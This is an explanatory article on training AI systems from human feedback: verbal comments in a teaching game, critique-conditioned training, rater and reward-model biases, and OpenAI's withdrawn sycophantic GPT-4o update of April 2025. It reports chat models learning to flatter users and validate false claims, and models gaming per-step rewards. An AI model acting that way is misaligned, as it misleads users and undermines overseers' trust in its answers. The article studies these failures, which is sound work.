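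But this describes only how the model changes, and the reward-maximising account often better predicts the direction of change. Rewarding length makes answers longer whether the model pursues high scores or has just acquired a habit of writing at length. Telling these apart requires a test in which the habit would lower the score, such as giving the model reliable information that short answers now score higher.

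The inferring account also fits two other parts of the process. A reward model learns from people's choices, but like TAMER it predicts their judgments rather than inferring what they really want. If raters score long answers too highly, an accurate reward model will too. A language model can also make inferences from feedback it reads during a conversation, including written comments, without any change to its weights.

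Positive reward cycles are less of a danger when a model gets one score for a whole answer, which is like rewarding the dog only when it enters the house. Repeating a good step doesn't raise the score unless the scorer favors repetition. If developers add up separate rewards for each step of a long task, they face the same problem as the dog's owner, because the model may learn to produce more rewarded steps instead of finishing.

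## Comments between partners in a collecting game

The people training virtual dogs could only pick a point on a scale. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let teachers type whatever they liked. A comment can offer only general praise ("good job"), but it can also name the feature that earned the praise. The researchers built programs that infer what the teacher values from such comments, and compared them with human learners.

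### The game and its comments

The researchers recruited 208 people online and put them in 104 pairs, each with a teacher and a learner. The learner steered a robot around a screen with 20 coloured objects, five in each corner, and had eight seconds to collect some, which was only enough time to reach one corner. Each object was worth between -10 and 10 points, but only the teacher could see the values. An object's colour determined whether its value was positive or negative, and its shape determined how large the value was. For one teacher, a pink square was worth 8 to 10 points and a pink triangle only 1 to 3. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could send the learner chat messages. Both players' bonuses depended on the learner's score.

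The comments were of three kinds. Evaluative comments, such as "good job", appeared in 63% of rounds. Descriptive comments, which name a type of object and often say whether it is good, appeared in 34%. Imperative comments, which say where the learner should have gone, appeared in 6%. A program classified the comments, so the percentages are approximate.

Teachers mostly began by describing objects and moved to plain praise as the learner's scores improved. When learners did badly on the sixth level, teachers went back to describing objects. This is sensible because praise adds little for a learner who has collected a random mixture of objects, but a learner who already has a good idea of what to collect may only need confirmation.

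### Splitting a comment into a sentiment and a target

The researchers' basic program, the "literal" learner, keeps a weight $w_k$ for each type of object, which is its estimate of how much the teacher values that type. From each comment it extracts a sentiment $\zeta$, a number for how positive the comment is, and a target $f$, which lists the types of object the comment is about as shares that add up to one. It then assumes that the sentiment is the average value of the target plus some noise:

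$$\zeta = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_Kw_K + \text{noise}.$$

This is a linear regression with the weights as the unknowns. The program starts with a guess of 0 for every weight and a variance of 25, which puts about 95% of its belief between -10 and 10. It gives the noise a variance of 0.5. After a first comment, its new estimate of the weights is

$$\hat{w} = \frac{25\,\zeta}{25\,(f_1^2 + \dots + f_K^2) + 0.5}\; f.$$

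The kind of comment determines what it is about. Praise is about whatever the learner has just collected, a description is about the objects it names, and an instruction is about the objects in the place it mentions.

Suppose a learner has collected four pink squares and one yellow circle, and the top left corner held two pink squares and three blue triangles. The table shows what the program would infer from each of three possible first comments, using invented sentiments of 10 and -10.

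| Comment | Sentiment | Pink squares | Yellow circles | Blue triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good job" | +10 | +11.4 | +2.9 | 0 |
| "The yellow circles are bad" | -10 | 0 | -9.8 | 0 |
| "Top left would have been better" | +10 | +7.4 | 0 | +11.1 |

"Good job" gives some credit to the yellow circle just because the learner picked it up, as a scalar reward would. The description changes only the weight it should. The instruction raises the weights of everything in the corner, although the teacher may have been thinking only of the triangles. Some weights exceed 10 because sentiment is on an arbitrary scale, which doesn't matter because the program uses the weights only to compare sets of objects.

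A later comment can also correct how the learner interpreted an earlier one. If the teacher says "good job" and then "the yellow circles are bad", the weight on yellow circles falls to -9.7 and the weight on pink squares rises from 11.4 to 14.5. The second comment doesn't mention pink squares, but if the yellow circle was a drawback, more of the praise must have been for the squares.

### What a teacher leaves unsaid

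People often leave out the judgment. A teacher who types "pink squares" probably means that they are good, but the phrase has no explicit sentiment. Its sentiment would therefore be zero, and the regression would make the literal learner almost certain that pink squares are worth nothing.

The "pragmatic" learner adds two assumptions, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that speakers say only what is necessary and relevant. First, it treats a neutral remark as mildly positive, with a sentiment of +15. Second, it assumes that teachers mention what matters, so after each comment it also updates every type of object the comment was not about, using a sentiment of -30. In the example, the comment "pink squares" would raise the weight of pink squares to 14.7 and lower the other two weights to about -29.

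The second assumption works well when a teacher names the best objects, but less well when the teacher complains. If the teacher says only that yellow circles are bad, the extra update also lowers the weight on pink squares, which the teacher may like.

### Recorded and live teachers

The researchers also trained a small neural network, with no built-in division into sentiment and target, to predict the teacher's values directly from the comment and the objects collected. They tested all three programs on comments recorded from the human pairs, then recruited another 148 people to teach one of the programs live. The table shows scores from Sumers and colleagues as percentages of the highest possible score.

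| Learner | Recorded teachers | Live teachers | Comments mixed from all teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 | 40.5 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 | 52.5 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 | 47.6 |
| Human | not tested | 44.3 | not tested |

The pragmatic learner outperformed the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The literal learner and the neural network did not differ significantly. Live teaching became more useful over the ten rounds, probably because live teachers could respond to what the program had just done, whereas recorded comments were about another learner's choices.

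The last column comes from a separate test, in which the programs learned from many teachers' comments and then played 100 other levels. Given only descriptive comments, the literal learner scored 40.6 and the pragmatic learner 58.2. Given only evaluative comments, they scored 38.7 and 50.4. The pragmatic learner's assumptions about what teachers left unsaid therefore helped most when the teachers named features. The literal learner gained little from having features named.

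The pragmatic learner's live score was close to the human average, but the comparison is rough. Human learners could see their points after each round, and the programs could not. On the other hand, the human average includes pairs in which the learner ignored the teacher or the teacher misunderstood the game.

### Language models that learn from comments

The programs in the collecting game relied on lists of words for colours, shapes and corners. Language models can interpret a much wider range of comments, but developers still often reduce them to labels or scores before training.

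In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people describe abstract shapes to a model that could see ten of them and had to select the right three to five. People naturally reacted to its selections with remarks such as "good" or "try again". An unmodified copy of the model later read these remarks and labelled each selection positive or negative, and the researchers retrained the model on the positive ones. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31% to 82%. The original model succeeded only 33% of the time when people played with it again at the end, so the improvement didn't come from people learning to give better descriptions.

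Versions of the system that also trained on negative remarks did worse. The researchers argue that being told a selection is wrong doesn't help much when so many others are possible. But a partner who says "deselect the last one" is also specifying what to change, and reducing the remark to a negative label discards that information. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and suggest extracting something more expressive, such as an explanation.

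Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, make the general argument against scores. Suppose one answer is correct but redundant according to its critique, and another is compact but full of typos. Both could receive a score of 0.8. If 0.8 is above the baseline, training reinforces the redundancy and the typos, although the critiques identified both as faults.

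Their alternative is to treat the critique as part of the model's input. They collect answers and critiques, put each critique in front of the prompt, and train the model to produce the answer that received it. The model thus learns what sort of answer earns what sort of comment. To get a good answer, the user puts a favourable critique in front of the question. In the ideal case, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ given a critique $c$ is

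$$\pi(y \mid x,c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;p(c \mid x,y),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x,y)$ is the chance that the answer would receive that critique.

Suppose 45% of the original model's answers are correct but wordy, 45% are short but wrong, and 10% are short and correct. A reviewer writes "correct and concise" on 60% of the short, correct answers and 1% of the others. Given that critique, the probability of a short, correct answer is $0.06/(0.06 + 0.0045 + 0.0045)$, or about 87%. The bad answers are useful for training too, because the model learns them together with the criticism they received.

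In a second stage, the model answers new questions, each preceded by a favourable critique. A reviewer comments on the answers, and the model trains on them paired with the reviewer's actual comments. An answer that was meant to be concise but turned out wordy therefore becomes an example of a wordy answer.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the reviewer. After both stages, the model averaged 38.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.4% for a model trained with GRPO on GPT-5-nano's scores and 27.0% for the original model. On general reasoning it scored 47.8%, compared with 47.5% for the best method that used scores. The method therefore matched training on scores but did not clearly beat it. Mathematics may also be a poor test of the method's advantages, because the correctness of the answer matters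 most and a single number can express that well.

Changing the critique gives better evidence that the model learned about particular features. On one set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 68.5% when the critique was entirely positive and 17.1% when it was entirely negative. The model included code in 74% of answers when the critique mentioned unnecessary code, 46% when it criticised only wordiness, and 23% when it was full praise. A scalar reward offers no comparable way to request one feature at a time.

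The method still uses some scores. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano's scores to choose the favourable critiques, and in the first stage they picked one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. Critiques that praised brevity also caused a problem in the second stage. The model wrote short answers, the reviewer called them concise, and training on those pairs made the next answers even shorter, so the researchers had to remove comments about length.

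### Turning reasons into a few named features

A person who only chooses between two options leaves no comment to interpret, but a language model can suggest reasons for the choice. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) use such reasons in *From Weights to Words* to narrow down what a preference model has to learn. Their model represents each option with 4,096 numbers, and one person's 20 choices are far too few to determine a separate weight for each.

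They show a language model 100 pairs of options from some domain, such as films, and ask it for five reasons why someone might prefer each option. The language model groups the 1,000 or so reasons into themes and condenses them into ten named features, such as emotional depth, action intensity and humour. It then compares options on each feature, and a regression finds the combination of the 4,096 numbers that best predicts those comparisons. The preference model now has ten weights to learn.

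After each choice, the program can also tell the person what it has inferred, for example that they love emotional depth. The person either confirms or removes the statement or, in another version, picks a different level from "prefer to skip" to "love". The program averages these responses into a vector $\bar{\theta}$ and chooses the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log \sigma\big(u_t^\top\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar{\theta}\rVert^2,$$

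where $u_t$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected options on the ten features. The first term is the Bradley-Terry model's fit to the choices and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls them towards what the person said, and $\mu$ determines how strongly.

The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, each making 20 choices. The named features predicted choices left out of the fitting better than ten random combinations of the same numbers did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. However, random combinations are an easy baseline. A standard statistical method that finds the ten unnamed combinations along which the options vary most predicted film choices about as well as the named features did, but was worse for dilemmas. For films, the benefit seems to come from having a few good features rather than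 from naming them.

People still need names for the features to comment on them. For dilemmas, confirming or removing statements improved accuracy by a further 4.5 points, and choosing a level improved it by 2.3. For films, choosing a level added 2.6 points, but confirming or removing statements had no significant effect. These figures rely on settings tuned afterwards on other participants. With the settings used during the experiment, only the effect of confirming or removing statements about dilemmas remained significant, at 1.8 points.

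This feedback probably reduces the number of choices needed at first. With only a few choices, the model that used it predicted much better than the one that didn't, but the gap closed as choices accumulated. The comparison doesn't account for the time participants spent responding to three statements after every choice, which they could have used to make more choices. The evidence is also weaker for chatbot answers. The researchers found 15 features of these answers, including conciseness, clarity and depth, but the features captured only 6% of the variation between answers, and no participants tested them.

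### When a comment misleads

A program can understand a comment's sentiment and still attach it to the wrong thing. In the example from the collecting game, suppose the program treats "the yellow circles are bad" as a judgment of everything the learner collected. The weight on pink squares then drops to -11.4 and the weight on yellow circles only to -2.9, so the program mostly penalizes objects the teacher may like. Such mistakes can happen even in this simple game, because the program that sorted comments into kinds was good but not perfect, and the neural network mishandled descriptions of bad objects, which were rare in its training data.

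Many comments have no clear target. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who isn't sure and suggests trying again. Their method can train a model on such a comment without turning it into a number, but that doesn't make the comment informative. When they replaced the reviewer's precise critiques with vaguer remarks from a simulated ordinary user, average accuracy in mathematics fell from 35.3% to 32.8%. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of feedback, and real users may be less consistent. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also warns that models trained to use critiques may learn to follow incorrect ones.

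The hardest errors to detect are clear, sincere reasons that did not drive the choice. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot answers, and the researchers sometimes replaced the answer a person had chosen with the one they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of 200 swaps, and many went on to justify a choice they hadn't made. Some of their justifications still fitted the original choice, so the reasons weren't always invented on the spot. The experiment also doesn't establish that people's reasons are usually wrong when nothing has been swapped. But it means that a plausible explanation is weak evidence of what someone was responding to.

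People's approval of an explanation has the same weakness. In the film experiment, participants who confirmed or removed statements preferred the resulting summary of their tastes to one based on choices alone, even though that summary predicted their choices no better. Later choices provide a partial check. If what people say about themselves doesn't help predict what they choose next, a developer can lower $\mu$ to give their words less influence.

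## Preference labels for chat models and what raters reward

Most people whose judgments train chatbots choose one of two answers without explaining why. Their reasons can therefore affect the chatbot only through the choices that the reward model learns to predict.

Suppose a user writes, "I water my cactus every day because it's so hot here. That's right, isn't it?" Answer A calls this a thoughtful routine and adds a bulleted list of care tips. Answer B explains in two plain sentences that daily watering will probably rot the roots. A rater who has never owned a cactus chooses A.

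### From the rater's screen to the chat model

The label can carry information only about features that differ between the two answers. Here those include agreement with the user, accuracy, length and bullet points. Both answers are in fluent English, so the learner can't tell from the choice how much the rater values fluency.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) call the features that vary within pairs of answers a dataset's measurable preferences, and the features that predict the raters' choices its expressed preferences. The measurable preferences depend on how the developer produced the answers. Raters for two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM used answers from 21 language models, which differ mostly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. For Community Alignment,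 a single model was asked for four answers expressing diverse values, so the answers differ more in content and less in style.

Raters can respond to any difference they notice, but the dataset usually stores only their choice. If ten raters judge the cactus pair and six choose A, a developer who keeps only the majority choice records the same label as if all ten had chosen A.

The reward model then receives the prompt, the answers and the label, none of which show whether the rater understood cacti or read to the end. It can also use features that the rater probably never considered, such as turns of phrase typical of one company's chatbot. Training under the Bradley-Terry model widens the gap between A's score and B's, which the reward model can achieve by giving more weight to agreement, bullet points or anything else that distinguishes A.

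The chat model isn't given the label. It writes new answers to other prompts and receives a score for each. If the cactus label slightly raised the reward for agreement, the chat model may get a slightly higher score for agreeing with somebody's mistaken tax calculation, even though no rater has judged that answer. With enough training, its answers may become more agreeable than any the raters saw.

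### One pair and a general rule

Raters can choose well between two answers and still teach the learner a bad rule, because the rule has to work for prompts nobody has rated. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since about 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The raters had good reason to reject those answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

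Something similar can happen with uncertainty. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points. The raters may have wanted an answer only where one was possible, but a model can learn from their choices to sound certain all the time. Movva and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on this dataset increases overconfidence.

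Raters also have limited time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of preference models, paid people $1 for a task of three to four minutes, or about $15 an hour, and required written reasons for their choice. That is enough time to compare the tone and layout of two answers, but it may not be enough to check every claim in them.

A rater who can't check a claim may judge it by how confident it sounds. In a 2024 paper, Tom Hosking and colleagues found that people were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. If raters miss errors in this way, they will reward assertiveness even when trying to reward accuracy.

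### Three roles for a rater

Instructions often leave it unclear whose standard a rater should apply. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI asked raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that a rater could read this as asking about company policy, community standards or the rater's own view. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's judgments.)

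Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every pair. In the second, evidence, a rater's judgment helps establish something independent of the designers' wishes, such as whether daily watering harms a cactus or whether most people find a joke offensive. In the third, authority, the raters' decision counts because they represent the public, even if the question has no correct answer.

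| Role | Suitable raters | Question to ask | Meaning of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Does this fit company policy? | Usually error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Usually error |
| Evidence about community standards | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Real variation that the data should keep |
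| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | A difference to settle by a fair rule |

The raters' role also determines what counts as bias. Suppose raters like bullet points and the designers prefer prose. If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgment, their preference is a mistake and the designers can overrule it, but if they have authority over style, the designers should accept the bullet points.

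OpenAI's InstructGPT team described its work as extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a chat room and used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft threshold for selecting raters. Anthropic's researchers, in work also published in 2022, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't select them by agreement. Coyne classifies this approach as evidence, but the researchers also discussed hard cases with the crowdworkers on Slack, which mixed the researchers' judgments into the supposedly independent evidence.

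Coyne recommends dividing a judgment into separate qualities and choosing raters for each. For the cactus answers, someone who knows about plants could judge accuracy while the designers decide on tone. Separate labels would also give the learner information that a single label loses, since A could win on tone and lose on accuracy. This approach costs more, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne's argument is based on published descriptions of training methods, so it doesn't show how much raters' choices would change if their instructions specified a role. He leaves that question open.

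### Features that predict raters' choices

Length was one of the first features that researchers suspected raters of rewarding. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that it correlated with raters' choices in preference datasets, and that a simple measure such as length could often replace the reward model in training with little loss in quality. But they had to choose to test length in advance, and raters may also reward features that nobody has thought to test.

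Movva and colleagues looked for such features automatically. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes data using a few items from a fixed list, then expressed each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model looked at pairs that differed strongly in a feature and described it in words. Another language model checked whether the description fitted other pairs. Finally, a regression estimated how each feature related to the choice:

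$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell\big).$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ answer $A$ has than the other answer, and $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts. Including $\ell$ prevents a feature from getting credit just because it makes answers longer. The table gives some of the resulting changes in an answer's predicted win rate, in percentage points. Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where visitors compare answers from different models.

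| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | -31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | -14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | -14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | -8 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps rather than abstract advice about mindset | +17 |
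| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Raters across the datasets agree on some features, such as direct answers and structured formatting, but conflict on others. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF preferred refusals of unethical requests, while Chatbot Arena visitors often chose the answer that complied. Raters were more likely to prefer a response with jokes on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but less likely to in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so the reward model may learn a compromise that suits none of the groups of raters.

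These features account for much of what a reward model can predict. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model. In one dataset with written reasons, 60% of the reasons matched at least one feature the method had identified in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. This modestly supports the idea that raters noticed these features, but the experiment with swapped answers showed that people also give sincere reasons for choices they didn't make.

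The results are associations. They also can't show how much raters reward accuracy, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness were among the qualities Chatbot Arena users favored most. For arts and humanities, users cared more about engagement, creativity and humor. Thoroughness tends to lengthen an answer and conciseness to shorten it, so a reward model that relies on length will misjudge at least one of them.

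### Preferences that are hard to put into words

Raters may also reward qualities that nobody can easily describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of preference these qualities account for, using 317 million judgments of 2.8 million texts. The judgments were decisions people had already made, such as upvotes for stories, acceptances of academic papers and prizes, rather than ratings of chatbot answers.

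They compared three ways of predicting the decisions. One used only checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests. Another added criteria written in words, which a language model applied to each text. The third trained a model on the texts and decisions themselves, along with the criteria. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the share of predictable preference that words capture is

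$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{words}} - 0.5}{\text{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5},$$

where AUC is the measure of accuracy. For upvotes on a Reddit forum for short stories, the written criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The articulated share is then $0.165/0.292$, or about 57%.

The written criteria did not account for 34% to 39% of the preference that the full model could predict in creative writing and peer review, or for up to 26% in some mathematics tasks and 28% in coding. On a mathematics forum, correctness checks barely predicted which answers people accepted (AUC of at most 0.55), while criteria such as whether the argument was brief and clear predicted this better (AUC of about 0.65).

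The missing part tended to be larger when more people took part in the decision. Expert selections were the easiest to describe and community votes the hardest. If this also holds for chatbots, votes from a large public website may reflect preferences that a written rubric misses, but the study didn't test that.

Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the missing part is tacit knowledge, meaning things people know but struggle to express. Two people who read texts with large gaps could name qualities that many of the texts shared, including clear writing, surprise and novelty. Part of the problem may therefore be getting a language model to recognise novelty from a description, rather than finding the word for it. Undetected spurious features could also make the gap look bigger, although the researchers ran several tests to remove them.

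When the full model and the written criteria gave different predictions of which paper was the most cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often. A reward model trained on choices could similarly learn what makes a chatbot's answer good without anyone having to define it, but it can also learn irrelevant features this way.

### Bias in the raters and bias in the reward model

If a chatbot uses too much jargon, either the raters liked jargon or the reward model rewarded it more than the raters did. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

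For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. The model then rewrote the exaggerated answers without it, so that both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

The bias toward lists came mostly from people. The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, and people's choices were similar. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models and human majorities disagreed on more than half the pairs, which is worse than guessing. Across all five features, the presence of the exaggerated feature had a correlation of -0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models' choices, so on average people slightly disliked these features while the reward models favored them.

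The training data may explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from it, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. A reward model that learned this preference exactly would give jargon a weight of

$$\log\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18,$$

which is small. But if two answers were otherwise identical, it would score the one with jargon higher every time, not 54.4% of the time. Counting which score is higher therefore makes a weak preference look like a strong one, and some of the disagreement that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured may have this cause.

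Even a small weight matters during training, because the chat model can gain a little reward by adding jargon to every answer, until the loss in clarity outweighs the gain. A slight preference among raters can therefore lead the model to use jargon routinely.

The comparison also involves two groups of people, the new raters and those who labelled the training data. For four of the features, the new raters had instructions to pay close attention to content and formatting and to justify their choices in detail, which may have made them less tolerant of jargon than the original labellers. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another reason, that an exaggerated feature is easier to notice when little else differs. Some of the gap may therefore come from how people judged the answers rather than from the reward models.

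Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found clearer examples of bias that appears after the raters have finished. They trained a reward model 25 times on different samples of PRISM and of Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 of the samples and missing from five. Their measure of memorisation is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) \mid \text{pair left out}\big].$$

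If a reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.9 when trained on the pair and 0.3 when trained without it, the score is the difference, 0.6. The model has learned the choice from that particular pair, because the patterns it learned from other pairs favor the response the rater rejected.

In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each answer mattered most. The reward model wasn't given the names, but it could recognise each model's style. It learned to score the output of generally popular models highly and had to memorise the cases where a rater preferred a less popular one. This shortcut often works because better models write better answers, although the identity of the model doesn't itself make an answer good.

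In Community Alignment, the reward model did much worse on unseen pairs from raters with no more than secondary education. Their English and conversation topics were similar to those of other raters, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, so the model may have been sensitive to some difference between the rounds.

The reward model also relied too much on simple features, such as length and compliance with the request, when scoring pairs it wasn't trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues used a small reward model with about a billion parameters, but a larger one from the same family led to the same conclusions.

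### Do raters reward flattery?

A common explanation for sycophantic chatbots is that raters like people to agree with them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this by separating deserved agreement, such as confirming a correct claim, from sycophancy, such as praising a user for watering a cactus every day.

They had a language model grade the user's claims for validity and the answers for agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 6. On 299 answers that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched the human majority about 92% of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

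| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | -2.3 |

Overall, raters favored agreement only slightly, and in all three datasets the two responses compared were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters' preference for agreement was weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. This is good evidence against the idea that raters everywhere reward flattery. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where visitors favored agreement most when a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid.

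A chatbot can learn to flatter even from raters who dislike flattery. Suppose, in an invented dataset, that 80% of users' claims are true and raters choose the agreeable answer 65% of the time for those. For the false claims, they choose it only 40% of the time. The agreeable answer then wins in

$$0.8 \times 65\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 60\%$$

of pairs. A reward model that can detect agreement but can't tell whether a claim is true will give agreement a positive weight. It will therefore reward agreement with false claims, although the raters usually voted against it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this kind of generalisation. To avoid it, the reward model has to know when the user is wrong, which for many prompts is as hard as answering the question.

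### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, then withdrew it because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout was complete by 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI had judged the behaviour unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

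OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. The company says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But user feedback can also reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

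The button might have this effect because the cactus owner who receives answer A is pleased to be told they are right and clicks thumbs-up before the roots rot. A paid rater has less at stake in the owner's opinion and also sees answer B. According to a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company admitted in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Along with the clicks, the update introduced more recent data and changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. Its account includes no measurements of their separate effects, so it can't establish how much was due to the clicks. OpenAI said that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. In a later test of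 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. That makes it plausible that memory played a role, although it isn't evidence about this update.

The tests before release had a weakness similar to that of the training. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, this kind of test makes a flattering model look good. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations looked fine. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive response from users and released the model.

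In Coyne's terms, the expert testers were extending the designers' judgment, since their job was to apply OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said that interpreting users' feedback correctly was its own responsibility. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

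### Giving raters better instructions and tools

Some of these problems should shrink if raters have clear criteria and can check facts. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a family of reward models, a language model first described each pair, including the type of task, how objective the choice was and what qualities the user wanted, and wrote guidelines for judging it. Human raters checked this information and made the final decision. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and a language model to run any code, but they couldn't let a language model make the judgment.

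For the cactus pair, the guidelines might tell the rater to check how often cacti need water. The rater would then probably choose B, and the label would reward accuracy instead of agreement.

People labelled only a small part of the data in this way. Language models labelled more pairs, especially ones like those the current reward model got wrong, after seeing similar pairs that people had judged. In a later stage, automatic methods selected and corrected data on a much larger scale, for a total of 26 million pairs.

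The resulting models did well on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model scores better content higher despite differences in style. The new model with 3 billion parameters scored 81.1, compared with 64.7 for an older Skywork model with 8 billion. The older model was trained on the same dataset as the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues found to favor jargon and vagueness.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' instructions and tools, because the new model also learned from far more data. Ablation experiments, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, are better at isolating such effects. Liu and colleagues report that their ablations confirmed the importance of human labels, of using those labels to guide language models, and of the rater protocol. This supports improving raters' working conditions, at least as one part of a larger process.

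Developers can also ask raters about features directly. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* combines a choice between two items with questions about their features. If someone says they prefer a mushroom because of its colour and shape, the learner can infer that its weight probably doesn't matter. For the cactus answers, a rater could say they prefer A's layout and B's accuracy, and the reward model would no longer have to infer which feature the overall choice was based on.

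### Correcting the data for known features

A developer who knows which features are spurious can change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They rewrote the rejected answer to include it and kept the original label. This added examples in which the answer with jargon lost, which offset the examples in which it had won.

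After this extra training, disagreement between reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

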